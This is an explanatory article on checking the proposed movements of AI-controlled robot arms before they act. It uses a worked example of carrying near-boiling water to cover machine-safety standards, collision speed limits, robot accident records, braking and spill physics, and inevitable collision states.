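# Checking a robot's actions before it acts, and harm that cannot be undone

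## From instruction to motion, and where a check can be placed

An embodied agent is an AI system whose outputs move a physical body, such as a car, a drone or a humanoid robot. In factories and laboratories, the body is most often a manipulator, a robot arm with a gripper or tool at its end, on a fixed or moving base. Since 2023, developers have increasingly controlled these arms with large neural networks that accept instructions in ordinary language. A pre-action check tests a proposed action before the robot starts it and can block or change it. A runtime monitor tracks the robot while it acts and triggers a response when something goes wrong.

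The basic reason to check a robot's actions beforehand is that, unlike software's output, they often cannot be undone. A user can delete a bad paragraph and an administrator can restore yesterday's copy of a database, but no command can undo a scald. For this reason, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, call direct interaction with the world the most dangerous property of such systems. They add that rollback, shut-off and sandboxing (running a system where it can touch nothing real) may all become much harder once the system has a body. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), the roboticist Vijay Kumar argues that online guardrails are not enough when "actions are associated with inertia, momentum and irreversible effects". Some software errors are also irreversible, such as leaking a password,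 and some robot errors are easily fixed, such as putting a mug on the wrong shelf. The argument therefore supports checking movements that could do lasting damage, but it does not yet show that every movement deserves the same scrutiny.

### One instruction, followed down to the motors

Suppose a person at a workbench tells an arm to bring the water to the table. The water is near boiling and stands in an open mug. The arm will carry it across the bench, where the person is still working, at 1 metre per second. If something goes wrong, the control system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. (The example is invented and the figures are round.)

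Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe the whole path from instruction to motion for a current model they built at the company Physical Intelligence. π0.7 is a policy, the usual name for a program that turns observations into robot actions. It is a vision-language-action model, which means its developers started with a network that already handled images and text and trained it further on robot data until it produced movements.

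A high-level model first turns the instruction into subtasks in plain text, one at a time, such as "pick up the mug" and then "carry the mug to the table." A world model, which is a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe or cause, can then generate pictures of how the scene should look a moment later. These pictures are optional, but they add detail that the text leaves out, such as whether to take the mug by the handle or the rim. The policy combines the subtask and any such pictures with images from up to four cameras and the current angles of the arm's joints. It then outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements issued at once. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps. The arm moves only at the last stage, when a PD controller, a simple and much older device from control engineering, sends current to the motors. The controller drives each joint harder the further that joint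 is from its target and damps the motion as the gap closes.

Other robots have fewer stages that a person could inspect. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, distinguishes three architectures. A monolithic model maps camera images directly to actions. A dual system passes numerical features from a slow vision-language model to a fast action module. In a hierarchical system, the upper model produces something a person can read, such as a line of text or a path across the image, and a separately trained policy carries it out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a hierarchical option for Google's robots, in which one model plans the steps and hands the movement to whichever action model the developer connects. The architecture matters for safety because a purely monolithic model may produce no plan to check. Its output may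 be only numbers for the joints, with no sentence about carrying a mug past a person.

The robot also follows each chunk for longer than one might expect. π0.7 executes 15 or 25 steps of a chunk before it starts a new prediction. Most of the robots in the experiments run at 50 steps per second, so this takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, during which our mug travels 30 to 50 centimetres. The arm keeps following the old chunk while the model computes the new one, and Ai and colleagues trained the model for delays of up to 0.24 seconds. In the worst of these cases, the arm is acting on a camera image 0.74 seconds old, and the mug has moved 74 centimetres since then, compared with a stopping distance of 20 centimetres.

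Taking in new images more often sometimes helps the robot, but it can also cause problems. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) varied both the length of the predicted chunk and the share of it that the robot executed. Chunks of about one second worked best in their simulations. With longer ones, the robot kept carrying out a plan for an object that had since moved. Executing fewer steps of each chunk did not always help, because one version of their policy barely moved during the first steps and replanning early repeated the slow start. Pausing to compute also hurt performance. When a real arm picked cubes off a conveyor belt, executing ten steps at a time, policies that stopped to compute succeeded in 20% of trials, while methods that computed during the motion reached 60–75%. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials, but the gap is large.

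### Why nobody can review the movements in advance

A conventional industrial arm repeats a path that an engineer has programmed. The engineer can run it slowly, measure the space it sweeps and fence it off. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* says industrial safety standards developed from the premise that a cage or a laser tripwire can limit the risk if you can map the path. Alexander Robey told Penn Engineering that shutting down at preset limits was often enough for such robots, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

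A learned policy has no such path. It computes each movement from camera images, and the possible inputs are far too many to list because a single image at the resolution π0.7 uses contains about 600,000 colour values. The arm may move differently if the mug's handle is turned a little or a sleeve comes into view.

Many current policies, including π0.7, also produce a chunk by starting from random noise and refining it, so one scene can lead to several different movements. The starting noise can make a large difference to success. Li and colleagues left a policy unchanged and trained a small additional network to choose its starting noise. Success on the hardest conveyor case rose from 0 of 5 trials to 9 of 15.

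Developers accept this unpredictability because it comes with the ability to work in unfamiliar places. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, and it followed most instructions there. But a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen will also make movements that nobody has reviewed.

Testing reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* puts typical published success rates at around 80–90% in controlled benchmarks, and notes that a failure may mean freezing up, breaking something fragile or hitting a person. An average success rate does not distinguish between these outcomes. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark results fail after small changes to the scene. If engineers cannot review the path beforehand, each proposal has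 to be checked as it arises. Software has to do this because there are several proposals per second.

### Hazard, harm, severity and risk

Safety engineers use four words more strictly than most people do. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the near-boiling water or the moving mass of the arm. Harm is the injury or damage, such as a scald across the back of a hand. Severity is how bad that harm would be. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, which depends on how often someone is within reach, how likely a spill is, and whether the person could get out of the way.

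The distinctions matter when deciding what to change. A lid makes a scald less likely but leaves the water just as hot. Letting the water cool to 40 °C removes the scald hazard. If the person goes to lunch, the hazard remains but the risk of injury falls almost to zero.

If the hot water is replaced with cold and nothing else changes, the joint angles, speed and chance of a spill are identical, but the worst likely outcome is a wet sleeve. A check that examines only the geometry of the movement cannot distinguish the two cases. It will either allow both, which is a miss in the dangerous case, or block both, which is a false alarm in the harmless one.

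### Four places for a check

The earliest place for a check is before deployment, when developers test a policy and train it to avoid dangerous behaviour. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for example, uses a benchmark that tests whether models understand physical risks and their severity. This work assesses the policy in general, so it cannot check each movement the policy proposes once deployed. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues that safety that exists only inside the model puts no barrier between a decision and its physical execution. If the model misjudges a new hazard, nothing outside it can stop the robot from acting on the mistake.

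A second place for a check is the plan. Before the arm moves, software can check whether it should carry an open mug of near-boiling water across an occupied bench at all. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists one such system, RoboGuard, which compares plans from a language model with rules that fit the context. A sound plan can still end in a bad movement. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) gives the example of a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips with its grip. Our arm could likewise plan to go around the person but then cut the corner.

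That is why a check can also be placed at a third point, between the policy's output and the motors. A check here examines the proposed movement itself and can block it, alter it or ask for another. Among the systems in *Towards Agentic Robots*, RoboSafe uses recent history to test proposed actions and can request a new plan, while CORE marks safety regions in the camera's view and filters control commands accordingly. Checks at this point have to be fast, because if a new chunk arrives every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, a check that takes two seconds will make the arm stop repeatedly.

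The last place for a check is during the movement. If the person reaches for a pen just after a chunk has passed every earlier test, only a runtime monitor can respond. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

Checks can be placed at more than one of these points. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) calls for layered guardrails that take account of context, and the Gemini developers describe layers that range from reasoning about an action before the robot takes it to low-level collision avoidance.

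*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on manipulation tasks with many steps and sorts safety methods by where they enter the system. Planning-time safety covers forming and validating the task before the robot begins it. Policy-time safety shapes the actions that the policy proposes, for instance by constraining its output or training it on human preferences. Execution-time safety covers monitoring the live interaction, overriding commands, handing control to a person and recovering from errors. These categories don't exactly match the distinction between checking before a movement and monitoring during it, because the survey defines them relative to the whole task. Execution-time safety can therefore include a filter that blocks a chunk of actions midway through the task, before the robot starts that chunk.

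Kim and colleagues also stress that errors can pass from one of these layers to another. If the vision system identifies the full mug as empty, every later step may look correct until the arm tilts the mug and spills its contents.

### Three grades of evidence

Kim and colleagues also grade the evidence for safety claims. A formal guarantee is a proof that holds within an explicit model. For example, one might prove that a filter always stops the mug short of a detected hand, given a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared. If worn brakes slow it at only 4, or the camera misses the hand, the proof no longer applies. Statistical support is a bound on the probability of failure under stated assumptions. An empirical result is a record of what happened in particular tests, with no guarantee for rare cases outside them.

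The last two are easy to confuse. Say the arm makes 200 test carries and spills nothing. That is an empirical result. If the carries are independent and future carries come from the same range of conditions, the same record supports a statistical claim: with 95% confidence, the spill rate is below about 1.5%. The assumption does a lot of the work, and a new mug or a busier bench can break it. (Even if it holds, 1.5% would allow a spill every 67 carries or so, which is poor comfort with near-boiling water.)

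Kim and colleagues distinguish between evidence about a plan, a whole trajectory, and live contact, and they do not treat one kind as a substitute for another. A proof that the planned route never crosses the person's side of the bench does not show that the gripper will keep hold of the handle.

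## Which harms done by a robot cannot be undone

If the gripper loses its grip on the mug's handle, the damage depends on where the water lands. It can be wiped off a bare bench, but it may scar a person's hand for life. Harm is irreversible when no available action, repair or healing restores the earlier condition. This depends partly on where the harm happens, because a breakage that a well-stocked laboratory repairs overnight may end the experiment in a laboratory without spare parts.

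### What it would take to put things back

An injured body has to heal itself, with a doctor's help where possible. A bruise fades and a simple fracture usually mends, but a deep scald leaves a scar, and a severed finger does not grow back, although surgeons can sometimes reattach it. The main reason to consider injuries separately from other losses is that nobody can buy an equivalent replacement for a hand.

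Owners can repair or replace most objects. If a robot arm drops an ordinary mug, the owner can buy another, but a mug made by a dead relative can't be replaced. Price is a poor guide to whether an object is replaceable. An arm that swings into a rack of standard components might ruin €50,000 of stock, which the supplier could replace in a few weeks.

Chemical and thermal damage often continues after the robot has stopped. Spilled acid keeps eating into a surface until someone neutralises it. If an arm tips a bottle of solvent onto a hotplate and then stops, the fire still grows. Some of these dangers, such as a stove left on, take much longer to appear. Mixing is also hard to reverse, because an arm that pours the wrong reagent into a flask cannot remove it by reversing the movement. This matters little if there is plenty more of both liquids, since the loss is then a few minutes and some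 glassware to wash.

A laboratory sample can be irreplaceable even if it has almost no market value. One example is the last remaining millilitre of blood drawn from a patient before treatment. The patient can give more blood, but not blood from before the treatment. Sometimes a precaution can make harm reversible. For example, the laboratory can freeze half of the sample in another room so that the robot arm can destroy only part of it.

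A robot can also leave a task in a state from which it cannot recover. It might push a mug to the back of a shelf, beyond its own reach, or strip the head of a screw it was meant to remove. Nobody is hurt, and a person could probably fix the problem in a minute, but a robot working alone at night is stuck until morning. A formal definition of reversibility therefore has to state whose actions count toward recovery.

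A permanent loss is not always worse than a recoverable one. Most people would accept a small permanent scar to avoid four months in plaster, even if they would recover fully afterwards. A check that ranked every permanent loss as worse than every recoverable one would get this case wrong. But the check also has to account for permanence, because a decision based only on the size of the loss would let the arm risk the blood sample.

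### How machine safety standards grade an injury

Machine safety standards explicitly distinguish reversible from irreversible harm, but only for injuries to people. ISO 13849-1, which covers the parts of a control system that safety depends on, has two classes of severity. Pilz, a manufacturer of safety relays, summarizes them as S1, a slight injury that is "normally reversible", and S2, a serious and "normally irreversible injury including death". IEC 62061, a standard with a similar purpose, has four levels of severity. The right-hand column below matches the two scales by their wording.

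| IEC 62061 score | Consequence | Corresponding ISO 13849-1 class |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Death, losing an eye or arm | S2 |
| 3 | Permanent injury, losing fingers | S2 |
| 2 | Reversible injury, medical attention | S1 |
| 1 | Reversible injury, first aid | S1 |

Engineers use the class and the probability of harm to decide how reliable a safety function must be. The word "normally" means that they grade an injury by its usual outcome, so they class a cut as S1 even though it could turn septic.

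Both scales combine permanence and severity in a single rating. The scale with only two classes puts a lost fingertip in the same class as a death. IEC 62061 scores those two harms differently, but it still ranks every permanent injury above every reversible one, so a lost finger scores 3 and a fracture that keeps someone off work for four months scores 2.

*Risk Assessment and Risk Reduction for Machinery* (Soranno, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the sensor company SICK in which the assessor first judges the level of injury and then how long the effect lasts. An injury that needs a doctor and takes more than three months to heal reaches the highest of four levels, alongside death, even if the person recovers completely. The paper's example of a small permanent loss is part of an ear lobe, which may leave hearing unaffected. The short version of the method puts that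 loss one level below the top. In the detailed version, assessors must choose the highest severity available whenever someone loses part of the body, which would seem to raise the ear lobe to the top level too and blur the method's distinction between severity and duration.

A spill from the mug is S1 if it reddens the skin and S2 if it causes a deep scald or injures an eye. Soranno and colleagues tell assessors to grade by the worst possible effect on health, so near-boiling water carried past a person is an S2 hazard. The lost blood sample has no grade on the same scales because losing it injures no one.

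### How contact becomes injury

Engineers have worked out the mechanics of blows in much more detail than those of spills or fires. The damage from a given force depends first on the area it acts on. A force of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, produces a pressure of 70 newtons per square centimetre through a rounded surface of 2 square centimetres, but 14,000 through a tip of 1 square millimetre. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle exceeds 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and causes sharp pain, while the ball stays below 50 and causes dull pain or none.

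The harm also depends on whether the body part can move away. A robot arm that strikes a hand in open air pushes it aside, and the force drops within a fraction of a second. If the hand is lying against a bench, it cannot recoil, so the tissue absorbs far more of the arm's energy, and the motors may keep pressing. Engineers call the brief blow transient contact and the sustained squeeze quasi-static contact. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives a permitted force of 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 newtons after that.

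Those figures come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO, the international standards body, has since included most of the specification's requirements in *Robotics* (2025), better known as ISO 10218-2. Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits appear unchanged in Annex M of that standard. ISO calls the annex "informative", which means it gives guidance.

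The limits mark the point where contact begins to hurt. Under the specification, accidental contact must not go beyond that point, and even slight injuries are unacceptable. Researchers at the University of Mainz supplied part of the data by pressing on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Because the rest came from older literature, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the limits preliminary in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They ran their own tests on 112 people.

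To test squeezing, an operator turned a crank that pushed an aluminium or foam block into the volunteer at 1 millimetre per second, until the volunteer felt slight pain and released it with a hand switch. In the tests of blows, a pendulum struck the same spot slightly faster each time. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions of the body. The physicians on the team ruled out any test on the neck muscle because a blow there might affect nearby nerves in ways they could not predict. The study therefore has no threshold for the neck muscle, which is one of the places where a designer would most want one.

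*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports experiments in which volunteers continued to the most pain they could bear. They began to feel pain below the limits in ISO/TS 15066 and found it unbearable above them. Very few of the people who reached that point had even minor bruises, so for blunt contact the limits allow some pain in some people but seem to leave a fair margin before injury.

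The size of that margin is unclear, and so is the point at which damage becomes permanent. Zanella and colleagues note that the injury data come mainly from post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which give little idea of where mild injury starts in a living person. An engineer can keep a robot below the pain threshold with some confidence, but nobody has a comparable table for the threshold of irreversible harm.

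### A speed limit for contact

Before a collision, a robot's controller cannot directly limit the force of impact, but it can limit the robot's speed. ISO/TS 15066 therefore includes a simple collision model that converts a permitted force into a permitted speed. The model treats the robot and the body part as masses *m*R and *m*H approaching each other at speed *v*, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.

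The spring reaches its greatest compression when both masses are moving at the same speed. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed as *m*R*v* / (*m*R + *m*H). Subtracting the kinetic energy that remains at that moment from the kinetic energy at the start leaves ½μ*v*², where

μ = *m*R*m*H / (*m*R + *m*H)

is called the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The missing energy has gone into the spring, and a spring that pushes back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for the speed gives

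*v* = *F* / √(μ*k*).

Setting *F* to its permitted maximum gives the highest permitted speed. Some earlier derivations assume that the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks at greatest compression, before any bounce.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for each part of the body. For hands and fingers, these are a force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms. Under the specification's rule of thumb, the robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. If our arm has 17 kilograms of moving parts and carries 1.5 kilograms of gripper and full mug, its effective mass is 10 kilograms.

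The reduced mass is then 10 × 0.6 / 10.6 = 0.566 kilograms. The stiffness in standard units is 75,000 newtons per metre, so √(μ*k*) is about 206. For a brief blow the permitted force doubles to 280 newtons, which gives a speed limit of 280 / 206 = 1.36 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, our arm would hit a free hand with a peak force of 206 newtons, which is within the force limit.

It would not do so if the hand were trapped. In Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, the proposed treatment of a clamped body part is to set its mass to infinity, since it cannot move away. The reduced mass then becomes the robot's full 10 kilograms. With the sustained limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed falls to 0.16 metres per second. Our arm is moving six times faster than that, and the model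 gives a peak force of 866 newtons. The same calculation for other parts of the body gives these limits for a 10-kilogram robot, in metres per second:

| Body part | Free blow | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or finger | 1.36 | 0.16 |
| Lower arm or wrist | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Chest | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The hand has the highest limit in the first column and the lowest in the second. It is stiff and bony but also light, so a free blow knocks it out of the way before much energy goes into the tissue. The chest, with an effective mass of 40 kilograms, hardly moves. A robot that slows down only near someone's torso would therefore miss the worst case in the table, fingers trapped between the arm and the bench.

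These numbers are less precise than they look. The speed limit applies to the relative speed of the arm and the person, so if the person reaches towards our arm at 0.5 metres per second, the closing speed is 1.5 and exceeds the limit for a free hand, even though the arm has not sped up. The rule of thumb for the robot's mass is often too cautious, according to Zanella and colleagues, but in some postures the arm's effective mass is higher than the rule gives, so the calculated speed is too fast. It is also not always clear which force limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how engineers interpret the specification of that name, identifies four readings for a contact that is very brief but happens while the body part is constrained. Choosing a limit of 280 newtons instead of 140 for that contact doubles the permitted speed.

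### Sharp tools, hot liquids and eyes

The model applies only to blunt contact. Behrens and colleagues explain that the specification does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, and they cite work that puts the boundary at a contact area of about half a square centimetre. The model therefore does not cover a gripper holding a screwdriver. A blade or needle concentrates the force until the skin gives way, after which the flesh no longer behaves like a spring. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a lightweight arm with screwdrivers, knives and needles and drove them into soft material such as lamb tissue. Although the arm was designed to work beside people, the tools penetrated deeply when collision detection was not used.

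The contact limits protect even less against hot liquid, because the injury does not depend on force. The formula includes the mass of the water in our mug, a few hundred grams, but not its temperature. The arm could brush the person's sleeve at a tenth of the permitted speed and still tip water down it. ISO makes a similar point in the introduction to ISO 10218-2, comparing a small harmful payload, a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, a box of paper tissues. The contact formula would allow the bolt to travel faster because it is lighter. The standard covers hazardous substances and fire in separate clauses, so an assessor should not expect the contact limits to cover them.

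The table of body regions has no entry for the eye. The closest is the face, with a limit of 65 newtons, but that entry reflects the stiffness of the cheek and jaw. For a 10-kilogram robot, it gives a speed limit of 0.14 metres per second if one does not double the force for a brief blow. Behrens and colleagues tested the forehead, the temple and the chewing muscle, but nobody tests pain limits by pressing on volunteers' eyes. A poke that someone would hardly feel on the cheek can blind them if it hits the eye, and IEC 62061 puts loss of sight in its top class of injury. For eyes, as for blades and hot water, the only sensible limit is one that prevents contact.

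### What the accident records count

On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, 25, climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the automated inventory system was not working properly. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, which was still running, crushed him from behind. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that the robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found his body.

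The earliest known robot death in the United States was missing from official records for years. In a later case, in 1984, a die-cast operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal, and the back of a robot, which he apparently thought was safe, clamped and crushed him against a fixed pole. The CDC (1985) called this the first documented robot death in the country, based on the information available to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH).

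NIOSH later tried to count such deaths systematically. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them the robot struck or caught the person while moving under its own power, and in 24 someone was doing maintenance, often clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Most cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

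Layne thinks the true number is probably higher, because some descriptions have too little detail for a keyword search to find. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* mentions an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths over a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. Layne does not discuss the difference, though he notes that "robot" has no agreed definition, which alone could change a total this small by a lot. Keyword searches can also return unrelated cases. The *Accident Search Results* for "robot" from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another who died of natural causes in April 2023.

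The main US source on serious nonfatal injuries is the set of reports that employers have had to file with OSHA since 2015. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in those reports between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries and mobile robots caused 27. Sanders and colleagues single out finger amputations as the injury to prevent once contact has happened, and recommend systems that can detect individual hands and feet. This is consistent with the contact table, which sets the lowest limit for a trapped finger.

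Employers have to report to OSHA only amputations, losses of an eye and hospital admissions, according to Electrical Contractor's *OSHA releases seven year lookback on workplace accidents*, and OSHA itself describes the reporting as incomplete. It received 70,206 such reports from 2015 to 2021, and robots account for roughly one in a thousand of them. A hospital admission can end in full recovery or in permanent damage. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, includes one such case from 2019 under the title *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. The worker had entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed the interlocked door. The entry records the ruptured intestines and the hospital stay, but not how well the worker recovered.

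In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) had three people review each of the 2,399 claims that matched their keywords, and kept 1,076. About 85% of these involved only medical care and at most seven days off work. A fifth were for overexertion, such as straining one's back while lifting robot parts, where the robot may not have moved.

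Each source selects injuries by severity, and the census of deaths includes only fatal ones, so neither the many minor injuries in the Ohio data nor the many amputations in the OSHA reports can be taken as typical of robot injuries. The Ohio insurer does classify disabilities by permanence, which is the distinction a designer of checks needs. It counts loss of sight in one eye as a permanent partial disability and a broken hand that should heal as a temporary total one. Time off work is only a rough substitute, since a worker who loses a fingertip may be back within a week.

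*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports another 369 accidents that injured operators in its Korean data for 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing. So the evidence comes overwhelmingly from factories, where most robots repeat programmed movements and most people know to keep out of their way.

These counts include no injury identified as caused by a robot running a learned policy, but that is little evidence about whether such robots are safe. The death census ends in 2017, the Ohio claims in 2020 and the OSHA study in 2022, and developers began to control arms with large vision-language models mostly from 2023. Even an early case would be hard to spot, because neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues recorded what kind of software moved the robot, though they did record whether it was mobile and whether it stood in a cage. The injury records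 for 2025 and 2026 will need to include the kind of software before anyone can compare learned policies with programmed ones.

A comparison would also need the number of hours that people spend near each kind of robot. Without it, 41 deaths could reflect a dangerous machine that few people approach or a fairly safe one that thousands work beside. The causes may also differ. Many of the people in Layne's data died because they were inside the machine's space with the power on, and he recommends full shutdown and lockout during such work. Checking a policy's proposed movements addresses a different failure, in which the robot is supposed to be near people and chooses a bad movement. These records also cover only injured or dead workers, so they would not include an arm that destroyed the last of a patient's blood sample in an empty room.

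## Why stopping can come too late

Suppose the person at the bench reaches for a pen, and their hand comes to rest 15 centimetres in front of the mug. The arm is moving at 1 metre per second, so it travels 10 centimetres in the 0.1 seconds its control system needs to react. That leaves 5 centimetres for braking, and the arm needs 10 to stop. The mug hits the hand 0.16 seconds after the hand appeared, still moving at about 0.7 metres per second, even though the control system worked as designed.

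### How far the arm travels before it stops

An arm moving at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during a reaction time *t*, and then *v*²/2*a* while it brakes at a rate *a*. For our arm, both distances come to 0.1 metres, so it needs 0.2 metres to stop. Braking takes 0.2 seconds, which makes 0.3 seconds in all. The same arm at other speeds gives these figures:

| Speed (m/s) | Reacting (cm) | Braking (cm) | Total (cm) | Time (s) |
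|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0.5 |

Doubling the speed doubles the reaction distance but quadruples the braking distance. The table's distances are also for a hand that stays still. If the person is reaching towards the arm, the gap closes from both sides, so a robot has to stay farther from people than its own stopping distance.

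### A stop that spills the water

Even a stop that comes in time can hurt the person, because the water keeps moving when the mug slows down. It piles up against the side of the mug facing whatever the arm is braking to avoid.

*Integrated planning and control for obstacle-aware spill-free liquid transport* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation between a container's acceleration, *a*, and the tilt of the liquid in it, θ. For level motion it reduces to tan θ = *a*/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). Braking at 5 metres per second squared therefore tilts the surface by about 27 degrees. In a cylindrical container of radius *R*, the water at the wall rises by *R* tan θ, so a mug with an inner radius of 4 centimetres spills unless the water starts at least 2 centimetres below the rim. Our mug is full, so braking this hard would spill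 it.

In practice 2 centimetres may not be enough, because 27 degrees is only the angle at which the water would settle, and sudden braking makes it swing past that angle first. Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) model the water as a pendulum in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*. By their formula, the water in a mug this wide rocks about once every 0.3 seconds. An ideal pendulum would swing to twice the settled angle, or 54 degrees, within 0.15 seconds, which is less than the 0.2 seconds our arm spends braking. Real water would splash over the rim long before it reached 54 degrees, so the doubling is only a rough guide.

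The arm could brake more gently. With 1 centimetre of free space below the rim, the surface can tilt by 14 degrees before water spills, which allows braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared, ignoring the overshoot. The stopping distance then grows from 20 to 30 centimetres. If the hand is 25 centimetres away, gentle braking keeps the water in only until the mug hits the hand, and hard braking avoids the collision but throws near-boiling water towards the hand.

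Hynninen and Kyrki measured this trade-off on a real arm carrying water in a cylinder 8 centimetres across. They stopped the arm from just under 0.5 metres per second in two ways. The first slowed the arm as quickly as possible, with some smoothing. The second also kept the predicted slosh within 5 degrees, tilting the container if necessary. The first stop took about 0.7 seconds, and the water tilted by 21 to 26 degrees. The second took about 1 second and held the water's tilt to between 5 and 6 degrees. Limiting the slosh did not always make the stop slower. At another point in the same motion, both stops took the same time, and the water still sloshed less in the second.

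Their arm took more than twice as long to stop as ours, even from half the speed, partly because of the smoothing and cautious limits on acceleration, so our 0.3 seconds is optimistic. The method also assumes that the robot can move in any direction while it stops and that every direction is equally dangerous, which is false when a person is sitting on one side. Hynninen and Kyrki add that a real coffee mug's shape can make their water model hard to fit or even inapplicable.

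Wang and colleagues spilled nothing in 30 trials on a real arm, with six combinations of container and liquid, by tilting the container into each acceleration. But they computed the route and the arm's starting posture before the carry began, and there is no time to do that when a hand appears halfway across the bench.

### States with no way out

When the hand is 15 centimetres from the mug, nothing has broken yet, but the arm can no longer brake in time. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, introduced the term "inevitable collision state" for a situation of this kind, in which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The state includes speed as well as position. At 0.25 metres per second, the same arm in the same place would stop with 12 centimetres to spare.

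The point of no return is the moment after which the robot can no longer prevent the harm, so it depends on what the robot can do. For example, if an arm that can only brake passes this point 20 centimetres from a person's hand, an arm that can also swing upwards may pass it later.

Harm can become unavoidable long before it happens. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If the plane can neither turn round nor stop in the air, a crash is unavoidable once it enters, though it may fly on unharmed for some time. The region of inevitable collision then includes the whole cave and every position outside from which the plane cannot avoid flying in.

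Inevitable collision states are harder to identify around people, because nobody knows where they will move. *Motion Safety with People* (Fraichard, 2015) considers two ways of handling this. A designer can assume that a person might go anywhere they could physically reach, but that area grows with time until it fills the room, so every state of the robot counts as an inevitable collision state and no movement passes the check. Or the designer can assign probabilities to the person's movements, but then the robot can only minimise the risk of a collision.

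Fraichard proposes a weaker guarantee, which he calls passive motion safety: if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. This would help a lot for an arm with an empty gripper, since a person who walks into a stationary arm usually gets a bump. It would help less for our mug, because someone who knocks a stationary mug of near-boiling water can still scald themselves.

### Working backwards from the harm

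Engineers find the states from which harm cannot be avoided by starting from the harm and computing backwards. For our arm moving straight towards a hand, contact at any speed above zero counts as failure, and we compute backwards in steps of 0.1 seconds. One step before contact, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second cannot stop in time if it has less than 2.5 centimetres left, even with full braking. Two steps before contact, an arm moving at 1 metre per second cannot stop in time if it has less than 10 centimetres left. During the reaction time, the arm travels for one more step at 1 metre per second, which adds another 10 centimetres and gives the 20 centimetres in the table.

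Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the general form of this calculation as

*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max*ₐ* *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }.

Here ℓ(*s*) is the safety margin in state *s*, for example the distance to the hand, and it is negative once the failure has happened. The function *f*(*s*, *a*) gives the next state if the robot takes action *a*. *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as it can. If ℓ is positive and *V* is negative, the failure has not happened yet, but the robot can no longer prevent it.

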